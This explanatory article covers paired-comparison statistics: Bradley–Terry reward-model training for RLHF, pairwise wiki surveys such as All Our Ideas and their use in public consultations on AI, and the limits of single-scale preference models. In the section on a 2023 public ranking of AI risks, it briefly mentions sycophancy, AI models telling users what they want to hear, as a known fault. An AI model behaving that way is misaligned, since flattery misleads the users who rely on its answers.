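Luce argued for the axiom on the grounds that people often narrow their options in stages. A customer might first rule out pie and then choose between soup and salad. The chance of ending up with soup is then 80% × 62.5%, or 50%, the same as when choosing from the whole menu at once. Luce thought the stages should not affect the final choice in simple decisions, but conceded that they probably do in complex ones.

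If an option's worth is defined as its chance of being chosen from the full set, then Luce's choice axiom implies that its chance of being chosen from any smaller set is its worth divided by the total worth of the options in that set. This is Luce's rule, and for two options it is the Bradley–Terry formula. Conversely, choices that follow the rule for every set of options satisfy the axiom.

RLHF relies on the axiom more heavily than the formula suggests. Annotators choose between two responses, but the language model can write an enormous number of them. The axiom would justify applying worths measured on pairs to a choice among that many. It can fail when some options closely resemble others, as AI responses to the same prompt often do.

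### The reward model's loss

In RLHF the items are responses, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. For the user who is panicking about a presentation, suppose the reward model currently gives the sympathetic response 1.5 and the curt one 0.3. The gap is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 0.77, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose the sympathetic response 77% of the time.

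Maximum likelihood works as it did for the taste test. The developer wants the reward model to make all the annotators' choices as probable as possible, and their joint probability is a product with one factor for each comparison. A product of thousands of fractions is too small for a computer to handle comfortably. Taking the logarithm turns it into a sum, and reversing the sign turns maximizing into minimizing. If y+ is the response that the annotator chose and y− is the other, each comparison adds this amount:

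loss = −log σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))

The loss is 0.26 if the annotator chooses the sympathetic response and 1.46 if they choose the curt one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the sum of these losses as the negative log-likelihood of the data under the Bradley–Terry model, so minimizing it is maximum likelihood estimation.

Training then changes the network's parameters to reduce the loss. This pushes the chosen response's score up and the other's down, with a strength equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. The strength is 0.23 if the annotator picks the sympathetic response, which the model rated as more likely, and 0.77 in the other direction if the annotator picks the curt one. The taste-test procedure similarly compared predicted with actual wins.

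### A network in place of a table

In the taste test, each version had its own entry in a table of scores. A reward model instead calculates a score from the text, and every adjustment to its parameters changes the scores of many responses at once, including ones nobody has written yet.

Statisticians had made part of this change by 1973, when A. Springall made the score a weighted sum of measured features. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley–Terry model* gives the formula as log πi = Σk xik βk, where xik is the amount of feature k in item i and βk is that feature's weight. For a soft drink, the features might be sugar and acidity. Once the weights have been estimated from comparisons, the formula can score a recipe that nobody has tasted. A reward model can likewise score new text using features that a language model extracts from it, and it can combine them in much more complicated ways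 than a weighted sum.

Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two AI models. The Arena had collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model had been in more than 26,000 on average. The Arena needs only a table of 130 scores. In reward modeling, each response usually appears in just one comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

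A table would be useless here because both of Ford's problems would occur everywhere. Every pair of responses would be cut off from all the others, and within each pair one response would have won every comparison, so its score would rise without limit. The reward model avoids these problems because its parameters are shared. If annotators favor the clearer explanation in thousands of unrelated pairs, the network learns to score clear explanations higher. Halpern and colleagues list three kinds of extrapolation this involves: from the responses annotators saw to new ones, from the prompts in the dataset to new ones, and from the annotators to everyone who will use the model. A table of taste-test scores requires only the last of these.

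Comparing each response only once also changes how we can estimate the gap between two responses. Thurstone measured it from the share of judges who preferred each item, but a single judgment gives a share of 0% or 100%. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that if someone prefers apples to oranges and bananas to grapes, those choices don't show which preference is stronger. The reward model can only infer strength from how consistently annotators choose across similar pairs.

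Kaufmann and colleagues try to infer preference strength from other clues, such as how fast an annotator answered, since quick answers often mean clear preferences. Their method ranks comparisons by speed within groups whose speeds are comparable, such as one annotator's answers, and trains the model to give faster choices larger score gaps. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. On artificial data, it matched the ordinary loss with 61% to 83% as many comparisons, but the researchers simulated the response times, so this is little evidence of how informative real annotators' response times are.

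Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true gaps between rewards, given enough comparisons. The proof assumes that a true reward exists and that it varies smoothly with the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text. The guarantee weakens quickly as embeddings get longer. With 1,000 numbers per embedding and moderate values for the proof's other constants, a thousand times as many comparisons would shrink the main term of the error bound by only about 3%. The theorem therefore does not explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of comparisons.

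They also question whether developers need the Bradley–Terry loss. If the reward model only has to pick the best of several responses, the order of the scores is enough. They tested a simpler method that labels each response a winner or a loser, ignores which response it was compared with, and trains an ordinary classifier. In experiments where another reward model supplied the labels, the classifier generally did better, though the Bradley–Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Their test used only the order of the scores, since it generated 500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model also uses the gaps between scores. In the ideal case, according to Halpern and colleagues, it multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward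 and β sets how strongly the reward affects the result. Doubling every gap would therefore change how the trained model behaves, even though the order stayed the same.

### Scores for different prompts

In ordinary preference data, both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so no comparison links the scores of responses to different prompts. You could add 10 to the score of every response to a prompt about roasting a chicken and leave all the other scores alone, and the loss would be exactly the same, because the 10 cancels out when the model subtracts one score from the other.

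So if the reward model scores a chicken recipe 4.0 and the sympathetic advice 1.5, no annotator's judgment supports the difference. A network tends to score similar texts alike, so the scores aren't random, but the gap between responses to different prompts depends on the network's initial weights and how training happened to change them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that don't use a reward model, uses this cancellation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) sets out the algebra. In the ideal case, the reward of a response is the sum of two terms. The first depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write the response than the original model was, and the second depends only on the prompt. Calculating the second term would require a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels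 out of the Bradley–Terry formula and DPO doesn't have to calculate it.

In principle, the missing links between prompts do no harm in reinforcement learning. The language model can't choose its prompts, so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt raises the average reward by the same amount whatever the model writes. The missing links matter when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to find which topics a model handles badly or to discard every training example that scores below a fixed cutoff.

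Sun and colleagues propose letting annotators compare responses to different prompts, mainly to make the labels more accurate rather than to give rewards a common zero across prompts. They assume that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, as two answers by the same model to the same prompt often are. In one worked example, annotators label only 67.5% of such pairs correctly, but would label 84% correctly if the quality of the responses varied about three times as much. Responses to different prompts vary more in quality because some prompts tend to get better answers than others, so the average gap is larger and the labels should contain fewer errors.

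In their experiments, cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt ones. Each reward model was trained on 40,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. To find out why, they had the language model write ten responses to each prompt and made two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked responses and the other pairing the best and worst. With the middle-ranked pairs, the reward model often learned almost nothing from same-prompt comparisons, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. With the best and worst pairs, this advantage mostly disappeared. The gaps between responses in ordinary random pairs were about as small as in the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that typical preference data would benefit from cross-prompt comparisons.

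The weak point is that Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model, with random errors added, to label the pairs. A reward model can compare any two texts because it gives each one a number. If it was trained on same-prompt comparisons, as most are, the offsets between its scores for different prompts are arbitrary, because no human judgment has fixed them. The researchers measured success by choosing among responses to a single prompt, so arbitrary offsets would not inflate the result directly. But their argument also assumes that a comparison's difficulty depends only on the size of the gap in score. A person asked whether a good chicken recipe is better than fairly good advice about a presentation may find the question hard however large the gap is, or may answer by deciding which prompt matters more.

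## Pairwise wiki surveys and All Our Ideas

In a pairwise wiki survey, every item answers the same question, so the site can match any item against any other and put all the scores on one scale. Respondents can also add items while the survey is running. Thurstone chose the 19 offenses for the crime study, so a student who thought another offense was worse than all of them couldn't say so. In a wiki survey, the student could have added that offense for later respondents to vote on.

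Matthew Salganik, a sociologist at Princeton, and Karen Levy, then at New York University, wanted to combine two kinds of question that survey researchers usually have to choose between. A closed question offers a fixed list of answers, which makes the results easy to count. An open question lets people answer in their own words, so the results take much more work to analyze but can include answers the researcher had not thought of. Salganik and Levy cite a 1979 experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they most wanted in a job. The closed version listed five answers, including high income and chances for advancement. Nearly 60% of the people asked the open version gave an answer that was not on the list.

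According to URENIO's *All Our Ideas*, a short profile of the website, the approach began with "Which do you want more?", a November 2008 survey for Princeton's student government, and the website followed in February 2010. Salganik and Levy cite earlier work, including Kittenwar, a website that asked visitors to pick the cuter of two kittens.

### Greedy, collaborative and adaptive

Salganik and Levy set out three principles for wiki surveys, pairwise or not. One is that a wiki survey should be greedy, accepting as much or as little as each person wants to give. A conventional questionnaire has a fixed length, so people who stop halfway are a problem for the researcher, and people willing to answer another hundred questions can't. Contributions to online projects are usually very unequal. For example, if Wikipedia had accepted exactly ten edits from each editor, it would have lost about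 95% of its edits.

A wiki survey should also be collaborative, so respondents write some of the answers. Many questionnaires have an "other" box, but respondents never see what others write in it. In a wiki survey, respondents vote on the answers others have added, much as members of a focus group react to one another's suggestions.

An adaptive survey uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. All Our Ideas does this simply, by showing pairs with fewer votes more often. Salganik and Levy thought better rules were possible, but noted that the pair that gives the most statistical information may be tedious to judge, and bored respondents stop voting. A good rule would have to consider both how informative each vote is and how many votes a person is willing to cast.

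Paired comparisons suit these principles because each vote is small. A respondent can stop at any point without leaving a form half finished, and a new idea can appear in the next pair.

### How a survey runs

The New York City Mayor's Office of Long-Term Planning and Sustainability used a wiki survey to hear from residents who don't usually come to public meetings while it was updating PlaNYC 2030, the city's sustainability plan.

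1. The owner of the survey writes a question and some seed ideas, so that the first visitors have something to vote on. The Mayor's Office asked which of two was "a better idea for creating a greener, greater New York City" and supplied 25 ideas from its earlier outreach.
2. The site picks two ideas at random, such as turning schoolyards into playgrounds for everyone and planting more trees where many people have asthma.
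3. The respondent clicks on one of them, or on "I can't decide", and a new pair appears. This continues for as long as the respondent likes.
4. At any point, the respondent can type in a new idea. It goes to the owner, who decides whether to admit it.
5. The site then pairs the admitted idea with the others.

Respondents can check the current ranking whenever they want, but Salganik and Levy put it on a separate page from the voting so that people would not see what others thought just before they chose.

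All Our Ideas weights each pair by 1/(n + 1) when choosing which to show, where n is the number of votes the pair already has. This helps new ideas catch up, whereas if all pairs were equally likely, old and new ideas would collect votes at the same rate and the old ones would keep their lead. Suppose a survey has 25 seed ideas, which make 300 pairs, and each pair has nine votes when someone adds a 26th idea. Each old pair has a weight of 0.1, for a total of 30. The new idea makes 25 new pairs, each with a weight of 1. The next pair will therefore include the new idea with a probability of 25/55, or 45%, compared with 8% if all pairs were equally likely. This advantage shrinks as the new pairs collect votes. The site also caps any one pair's probability at 5% so that people don't see the same two ideas repeatedly.

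As a result, only late visitors judge ideas that are added late. Salganik and Levy warn that their estimates will be off if early and late visitors want different things.

Letting the site pick the pairs makes rigging hard but not impossible. In an earlier survey, one respondent kept clicking "I can't decide" until a favorite idea appeared, then voted for it. The site now ignores any vote that immediately follows an "I can't decide". In New York this rule threw out 2,027 votes, about 7% of those cast, and Salganik and Levy accept that some of these votes were legitimate. The "I can't decide" answers made up a tenth of all responses, and they don't affect the scores because the statistical model doesn't include them. Christiano and colleagues also discarded such answers.

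The site has no login, so a "respondent" is a browser session, which ends after ten minutes without activity, and one person can count as several. For a while, a software error also started a new session after every vote for some visitors. In the New York data, 710 apparent respondents were actually 52 sessions, and correcting this reduced the total number of respondents from 2,094 to 1,436.

### Scoring with an opinion matrix

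The statistical analysis in the paper has two steps. The first is to estimate an opinion matrix, a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each idea. The entry θjk is how much respondent j values idea k, and the gap between two entries in a row gives the chance that this respondent will choose one idea over the other:

P(j chooses a over b) = Φ(θja − θjb)

Φ uses the normal curve to convert a gap into a share, so a gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 1 gives 84%. This is Thurstone's model with a separate scale for each respondent. Case II had combined variation in one respondent's choices with disagreement between respondents, but here Φ accounts for the first and the differences between rows account for the second.

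The New York matrix had 1,397 rows and 269 columns, or about 376,000 entries, which Salganik and Levy estimated from 26,604 usable votes. Each vote bears directly on only two entries, so no vote bore directly on about 90% of them. The model fills these gaps by assuming that the values people place on an idea follow a normal distribution around that idea's average, with a standard deviation of 1. If a respondent never saw an idea, the model draws a value from that distribution. The more votes a respondent cast, the more their row reflects their own choices.

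Salganik and Levy set the standard deviation to 1 rather than estimating it. Repeating the analysis with 0.5 and 2 gave essentially the same results. This suggests that the width of the distribution matters little, but it doesn't test the distribution's shape or whether the people who voted on an idea resemble those who didn't. Salganik and Levy expected their assumption about the distribution of opinions to cause the most trouble, for example if vegans who love bicycles voted more often than everyone else.

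The second step is to reduce each column to one score:

score of idea i = 100 × the average of Φ(θji − θjk) over every respondent j and every other idea k

An idea's score is the estimated chance that it would beat a randomly chosen idea for a randomly chosen respondent. For example, suppose a survey has two respondents, Ana and Ben, and three ideas: the schoolyards, trees and bike lanes. Ana values the schoolyards at 1 and the other two at 0, so she would choose the schoolyards over either of them 84% of the time. Ben values the schoolyards at 0, trees at 0.5 and bike lanes at 1, so he would choose the schoolyards 31% of the time against trees and 16% against bike lanes. The schoolyards' score is the average of 84, 84, 31 and 16, which is 54.

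Ana wants the schoolyards and Ben doesn't, yet a score of 54 looks like mild approval. Salganik and Levy estimated the matrix first partly because it preserves this disagreement, which is lost in the score. A researcher could also use the matrix to look for ideas that appeal to the same people.

The score in effect estimates the Borda count, which ranks items by how often they beat the others on average, so it depends on what else is in the survey. If an idea scores 60 against 24 rivals and respondents then add 24 weak ideas that it beats 80% of the time, its score rises to 70 without anyone changing their mind. Comparing scores from different surveys therefore doesn't show which idea has more support. An owner who admits or rejects new ideas also affects the scores of existing ones.

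### The website's quick formula

Fitting the opinion matrix took about 36 hours for each survey on a fast desktop computer. The website shows a live ranking, so it needs something faster:

score = 100 × (w + 1) / (w + l + 2)

Here w is the number of times the idea has won and l is the number of times it has lost. The formula adds one win and one loss to every idea's record. An idea with 30 wins and 10 losses scores 100 × 31/42, or 73.8, a little below its winning percentage of 75. A new idea with no votes starts at 50, and an idea that has won its only comparison scores 67 rather than 100. For an idea with 300 wins and 100 losses, the extra votes hardly matter, and the score is 74.9.

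This formula counts every vote equally, so a person who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once. Beating the most popular idea also counts the same as beating the least popular one, which is close to Zermelo's complaint about counting wins in chess. Random pairing reduces the effect of uneven opposition, because every idea meets a broad mix of others. In the New York and OECD surveys, the quick scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with the scores from the matrix. The two methods would give much the same overall picture, but with more than 250 ideas, closely ranked ideas near the top could still change places.

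### New York and the OECD

The paper reports two surveys in detail. New York's ran from October 2010 to the end of January 2011, alongside community meetings in all five boroughs. The other was for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises on economic and social policy. It ran for a month in the fall of 2010, before a meeting of education ministers, and asked about "the most important action we need to take in education today".

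| | New York | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,436 | 1,668 |
| Responses, including "I can't decide" | 31,893 | 28,852 |
| Seed ideas | 25 | 60 (6 later withdrawn) |
| Ideas that respondents submitted | 464 | 534 |
| Submitted ideas that the owner admitted | 244 | 231 |
| Ideas at the end | 269 | 285 |
| Respondents' ideas in the top ten | 8 | 7 |

Participation was lopsided, as expected under the greedy principle. If Salganik and Levy had kept only the first ten responses from each person and dropped everyone who gave fewer than ten, they would have lost about three quarters of the data in each survey. The figures for submitted ideas are harder to interpret, because the Mayor's Office uploaded some ideas in bulk from paper notes taken at community meetings and didn't record which ones.

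Respondents wrote eight of New York's top ten ideas, but they had also written 91% of the final list, so about nine of the top ten should have been theirs if their ideas had been as good as the seed ideas. At the OECD, they wrote 81% of the list and seven of the top ten. Salganik and Levy found that respondents' ideas scored lower on average than seed ideas but varied more, with some among the worst and some among the best. Because respondents contribute so many ideas, an owner who wants to find the few best ones benefits even when the typical contribution is poor.

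Interviews with the officials clarified what the open list added. One successful New York idea was to "plug ships into electricity grid so they don't idle in port". It was not among the seed ideas, and an official said it linked energy and freight, which the office handled separately. In other cases only the wording was new. The top idea was "Keep NYC's drinking water clean by banning fracking in NYC's watershed", whereas the office would have written about protecting the watershed without naming fracking, a method of drilling for oil and gas. At the OECD, officials liked "Teach to think, not to regurgitate" because they would never have phrased it that way. One noted that the top priorities read like statements of principle and called the style "sort of constitutional language".

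Neither survey used random sampling, for practical reasons, so the results describe only the people who took part. New York publicized its survey at the meetings and on social media, and its results don't show that New Yorkers as a whole put a fracking ban first. Salganik and Levy regard a wiki survey as a way of asking questions, which researchers can combine with any way of recruiting respondents, including random sampling. They left for later studies whether respondents answer consistently, for instance by choosing the same idea when the same pair comes up twice.

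New York's 269 ideas make about 36,000 pairs, more than the number of usable votes, so thousands of pairs never got a vote. But each idea appeared in about 200 votes on average, each time paired with another idea chosen fairly randomly, which is plenty for a rough score.

### A public ranking for OpenAI

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to help govern new technology, used All Our Ideas in one of a series of consultations called Alignment Assemblies. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant it would join a discussion with participants and consider and respond to the results, but it did not promise to do what the public asked.

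The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a two-week process in which 1,000 Americans used All Our Ideas to rank completions of a prompt about making AI safe for the public, which ended "I want to make sure…". The organizers matched the group to the national census on gender, age, income and region, which New York and the OECD had not attempted. OpenAI also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, but the organizers' description of their method covers only the 1,000.

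The organizers hoped to find out which risks the public wanted AI companies to measure, so most of the 92 seed statements they wrote were about things a test could check, such as whether a language model pretends to be human. Participants could add their own statements. Following moderation rules set in advance, the organizers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense (one read "Kkk"), hateful or offensive, irrelevant, or impossible for them to act on, such as one saying that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". They also rewrote some confusing statements and resubmitted them. That left 136 statements, 44 of them from participants.

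A company looking for advice can sensibly remove statements that no one can act on. But a ranking covers only the items on the list, so this one can't show how many of the 1,000 would have put stopping AI development above everything else. The owner of any wiki survey can reject ideas, and the OECD rejected more than half of those it received. This case is different because the rule excluded an opinion about the question under discussion.

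The organizers describe each statement's "priority score" as a ratio of wins to losses, but the scores much more likely come from the website's formula. Under that formula, the top score of 67 means that the statement won about two votes out of three. As a ratio, it would mean 67 wins for every loss.

All of the top five statements came from participants:

- People should fully understand what AI models are and how they work, because "Over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern" (67).
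- There should be enough regulation to make AI a positive for society (66).
- AI should have controls for checking facts, detecting hate speech and violence, and refusing harmful questions (64).
- People should use AI to help others and not to hurt them (64).
- Nobody should use AI for subversive purposes, and its developers should be transparent (63).

This result is more striking than New York's. Participants had written only a third of the list, and if authorship made no difference, they would take all five top places about three times in a thousand. But the winning statements also differ from the seeds in form. The organizers wrote each seed around one concern, while the third-placed statement combines several and can attract a vote from anyone who worries about any of them. Broad aims such as helping people also draw few objections. OECD officials had noticed in 2010 that broad statements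 of principle did well. So some of the participants' advantage may come from the breadth of their statements rather than a better sense of what matters.

The lowest score, 20, went to "Get rid of regulations and disclaimers on just let it run wild". From this and the runner-up at the top of the ranking, the organizers concluded that people want regulation. But the third-lowest score, 35, went to "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons". Participants seem to have favored regulation in general and disliked both extremes, though we can't tell from the scores whether the same people rejected both.

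Another statement in the bottom five, with a score of 37, was "The language model does just repeat what the person using it will agree with". The author almost certainly meant "doesn't", since sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, is a well-known fault. Anyone who wanted honest answers and read the sentence as written would have voted against it, so its low score is no evidence that people don't care about sycophancy.

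After the vote, the organizers sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores. Oversight, public understanding and governance scored highest, ahead of every category of specific risk, the highest of which was misuse. Governance had by far the most statements, 32, and the organizers consider its third place more significant for that reason. They have a point, since governance statements were often paired with each other and one had to lose each time, which pulls the category's average toward 50. The top two categories had only five statements each, so their averages depend heavily on individual wordings.

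Six participants then met with OpenAI. Several worried about depending on AI, partly because they saw that dependence in themselves. One compared it with GPS, which has left people less able to remember their way around, and feared losing the ability to think critically. The organizers had meant to recommend tests of AI models, but the only tests they recommended developing were for overreliance. Because the public cared more about oversight, they also recommended that companies monitor the effects of their products after release, show that they enforce their usage rules, share data on how people use AI, explain the technology in plain language, and create more forums for public input.

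In its reply, which the organizers printed, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer account. It cited work already under way, including grants to ten teams studying democratic input to AI and a network of outside testers, and committed to research and partnerships "aligned with the report's recommendations". It did not accept or reject individual recommendations, set any dates, or mention using the ranking to train a model. The scores went to people, who could weigh them against other information.

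The Collective Intelligence Project has since moved closer to measuring how models behave. *Democracy and AI*, the organization's review of its work in 2025, describes a deliberative process in which about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives worked out what political bias in AI means. The process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria that developers can use to test models directly, while the 2023 ranking could only suggest what to test.

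### New Jersey's workers

In the summer of 2024, New Jersey used All Our Ideas to ask private-sector workers what generative AI's biggest effect on the state's workforce would be over the next five years. The *NJ AI Task Force Report* counts 2,200 participants and nearly 68,000 responses over three weeks, about 31 per person. The survey was anonymous and available in English and Spanish.

The New Jersey survey differed from the earlier ones in who wrote the items. Labor economists supervised software that searched the web and extracted findings from hundreds of papers, and AI helped turn the results into 96 short statements. Of these, 59 described challenges, such as job losses, and 37 described opportunities. According to Citizens Foundation's *From 2,200 Worker Voices to AI Policy* (2025), language models generated all 96. The final ranking also has 96 statements, so it seems to include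 none written by respondents. The survey kept the pairs and the greediness but made little use of respondents' own ideas, which had supplied most of the top items in the other three surveys.

Respondents were pessimistic. The top-ranked prediction was that privacy law would struggle to keep up with AI surveillance, followed by less secure jobs and more unemployment among older workers. Almost all of the top 50 statements were negative, whereas about 30 would have been if respondents had no leaning, since negative statements made up 61% of the list.

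The task force concluded that many workers have deep fears about AI, while noting that its respondents were not a representative sample. The wording of the question may also have contributed to this result. It asked for the biggest effect, so a person who expects AI to do more good than harm could still consistently choose surveillance if no single benefit seemed as large. A few weeks earlier, the state had sent a conventional questionnaire to its public employees, and 5,158 had replied. Of these, 67% expected AI to bring workers more positive than negative changes, and only 25% feared job displacement. The two surveys differed in both respondents and format, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the format. The task force relied on a third survey, which drew its respondents from a probability-based panel of New Jersey adults, for findings that would apply to the whole state.

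The ranking then went into Policy Synth, the software that had gathered the material for the statements. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Collective Intelligence* (Biarnason, Gambrell and Lanthier-Welch, 2024) describes how a language model in Policy Synth searches the web for problems and possible solutions and ranks them with Elo scores, as in chess. The software then combines and alters the best solutions over several rounds, keeping changes that improve them. So the workers' votes on problems fed a second ranking, in which an AI model did the judging. The software's designers present this as a way to extend human judgment, and people can review and edit the results at every stage.

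Policy Synth produced 1,101 proposals for 15 concerns that workers had ranked highly, and another 1,451 from its own research. The working group cut these to 40, from which it drew its recommendations. The task force's summary lists four workforce recommendations, which cover AI training, job market data, help with changing careers, and support for small businesses. None of them is about workplace surveillance or privacy law, although workers ranked surveillance first and it was one of the working group's eight priority areas. Other parts of the task force's plan call for privacy protections in the state's own use of AI. The workers' votes influenced which problems the officials looked into, and the officials then weighed what the state could do about them.

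### The tool today

When Salganik and Levy wrote their paper, people had created about 5,000 wiki surveys on All Our Ideas and given about 5 million responses. The Citizens Foundation, a nonprofit in Reykjavík that builds tools for public participation, has since taken over the software from Princeton. It runs a new version of the website and has added wiki surveys to Your Priorities, its platform for public debate and participatory budgeting, with AI translation and moderation. It counts 30,957 surveys and about 69 million votes since 2010.

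The numbers are comparable to those of commercial preference data, but the votes serve a different purpose.

| | Pairwise wiki survey | RLHF data |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the items | The owner writes seed ideas and respondents add others, if the owner approves. In New Jersey, AI wrote the list. | Language models, usually two responses to each prompt |
| Who votes | Anyone who visits the site, or a group that the organizers recruit | Annotators whom the developer pays, and often another AI model |
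| Comparisons per item | About 200 in New York | Usually one |
| What the score is for | Officials or companies read the ranking and decide what to do | A training algorithm makes the model more likely to write high-scoring responses |

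## The assumption of a single scale

A reward model gives each response one number and predicts the result of any comparison from those numbers alone. In the logarithmic form of the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that response i beats response j equal λi − λj, the difference between their scores. The log-odds that A beats C must therefore equal the log-odds that A beats B plus the log-odds that B beats C.

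### More than a consistent order

Critics of reward models usually object that people can choose in a circle, taking A over B, B over C and C over A. The one-number rule can also fail for a judge whose choices are transitive, meaning that they contain no such circles.

When judges don't always make the same choice, the mildest definition of transitivity is weak stochastic transitivity. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) defines it as the condition that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. Single-scale models go further and predict how often A beats C from the other two rates. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, both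 Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V predict that A will beat C about 85% of the time.

| A actually beats C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | One scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 75% | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 60% | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 40% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Thurstone's internal check, which compared predicted shares with actual ones, tested the requirement in the last column.

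Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, show how the one-scale assumption fails in stages as circular preference grows. They work with judgments that record a margin as well as a winner, and split the average margins into a part that one scale can explain and a circular part. Suppose A, B and C are evenly spaced on a scale, α units apart, and a circular preference adds β units in favor of A over B, B over C, and C over A. Any β above zero breaks the one-scale rule. Strong transitivity fails once β exceeds half of α, but the judge's choices become circular only when β exceeds twice α. A statistical test can therefore reject a single scale for a judge who never contradicts an overall ranking, as *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) also points out.

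### A judge who never wavers

Suppose a judge scores three responses on three qualities and always picks the one that wins on more of them.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A judge might compare A, B and C on accuracy, brevity and warmth, and prefer whichever of a pair is better on two of the three. B beats A on brevity and warmth, C beats B on accuracy and warmth, and A beats C on accuracy and brevity. The judge would give the same answers every time, but the preferences form a circle.

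Now fit a Bradley–Terry model to 100 judgments of each pair. Each response wins 100 of its 200 comparisons. Since the best fit makes predicted wins match actual wins, each response's two predicted chances of winning must add up to 1. Writing a, b and c for the scores, the conditions for A and B are:

σ(a − b) + σ(a − c) = 1

σ(b − a) + σ(b − c) = 1

Two values of σ add up to 1 only when one gap is the negative of the other. So a − b = c − a, and a − b = b − c. The three gaps are therefore equal, and because they add up to zero, each is zero. The model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although the judge chose the same way 100 times out of 100. The loss is 0.69 per comparison, the same as if the judge had tossed a coin, and collecting more judgments doesn't lower it.

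The points for each response add up to 6, so a judge who summed them would call this a three-way tie, and equal scores would be right. Our judge's preferences form a circle because the judge counts the qualities on which a response wins and ignores the size of each win. Any judge who adds up the qualities with fixed weights has a single scale, however many qualities there are. Assuming a single scale therefore means assuming that judges make the same trade-offs in every pair.

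### What "better" names

Thurstone told judges which quality to compare, such as the seriousness of an offense. RLHF instructions are vaguer. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for developing methods that learn from human feedback, includes the guidance given to its annotators. They were warned about repetitive answers and made-up information, encouraged to use their aesthetic sense for things like poems, and told that "ultimately, you should decide which response is better" by their own judgment and preference. The quality being compared is therefore whatever the annotator had in mind for that pair.

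People can prefer one answer to another for many reasons. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), people looked at pairs of chatbot answers and picked a likely reason for the preference. A list of 21 kinds of reason covered more than 90% of cases, and people chose "other" 8% of the time.

Preferences that depend on several qualities can still fit a single scale. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, scored pairs of long answers on nine qualities and fitted fixed weights to predict which answer people had preferred. Coherence and completeness had the largest weights. These simple models predicted people's choices about as well as leading AI judges did. Fixed weights combine the qualities into a single scale, so this is fair evidence that one scale can predict preferences fairly well, though matching the AI judges is a modest standard.

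The assumption of a single scale can fail when an annotator weighs criteria differently from pair to pair. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes an annotator who prefers sentence 1 to sentence 2 and sentence 2 to sentence 3 for their grammar, but prefers sentence 3 to sentence 1 for its fluency. The paper treats this circle as the annotator's error, and proposes counting such circles to check consistency without asking anyone the same question twice. That makes sense when the instructions name grammar as the criterion, but an annotator asked only which response is better can produce a circle while following the instructions.

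### Circles in the laboratory

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting circular triads, meaning sets of three items in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The number of circular triads follows from each item's number of wins. In a set without a circle, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with w wins beats both members of w(w − 1)/2 pairs, so adding this up over all the items gives the number of sets without a circle, and the rest are circular. Their coefficient of consistence is 1 minus the ratio of circular triads to the largest number possible. A judge who tosses a coin for each comparison makes a circle in a quarter of the sets on average.

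The best-known experiment is in Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky, a psychologist, offered people pairs of gambles drawn from a series of five. The chance of winning rose along the series from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the chance of winning as a colored slice on a wheel. Neighboring gambles differed by only 1/24, so it was tempting to ignore the odds and take the bigger prize. Between the two ends of the series the difference was obvious, and some people then chose the better odds. Several of the eight participants chose in a circle, preferring each gamble to the next one in the series but the last to the first. Tversky had selected those eight from a larger group because a preliminary session suggested they were likely to do this. The experiment therefore shows that circular choices can happen, but it is little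 evidence of how common they are.

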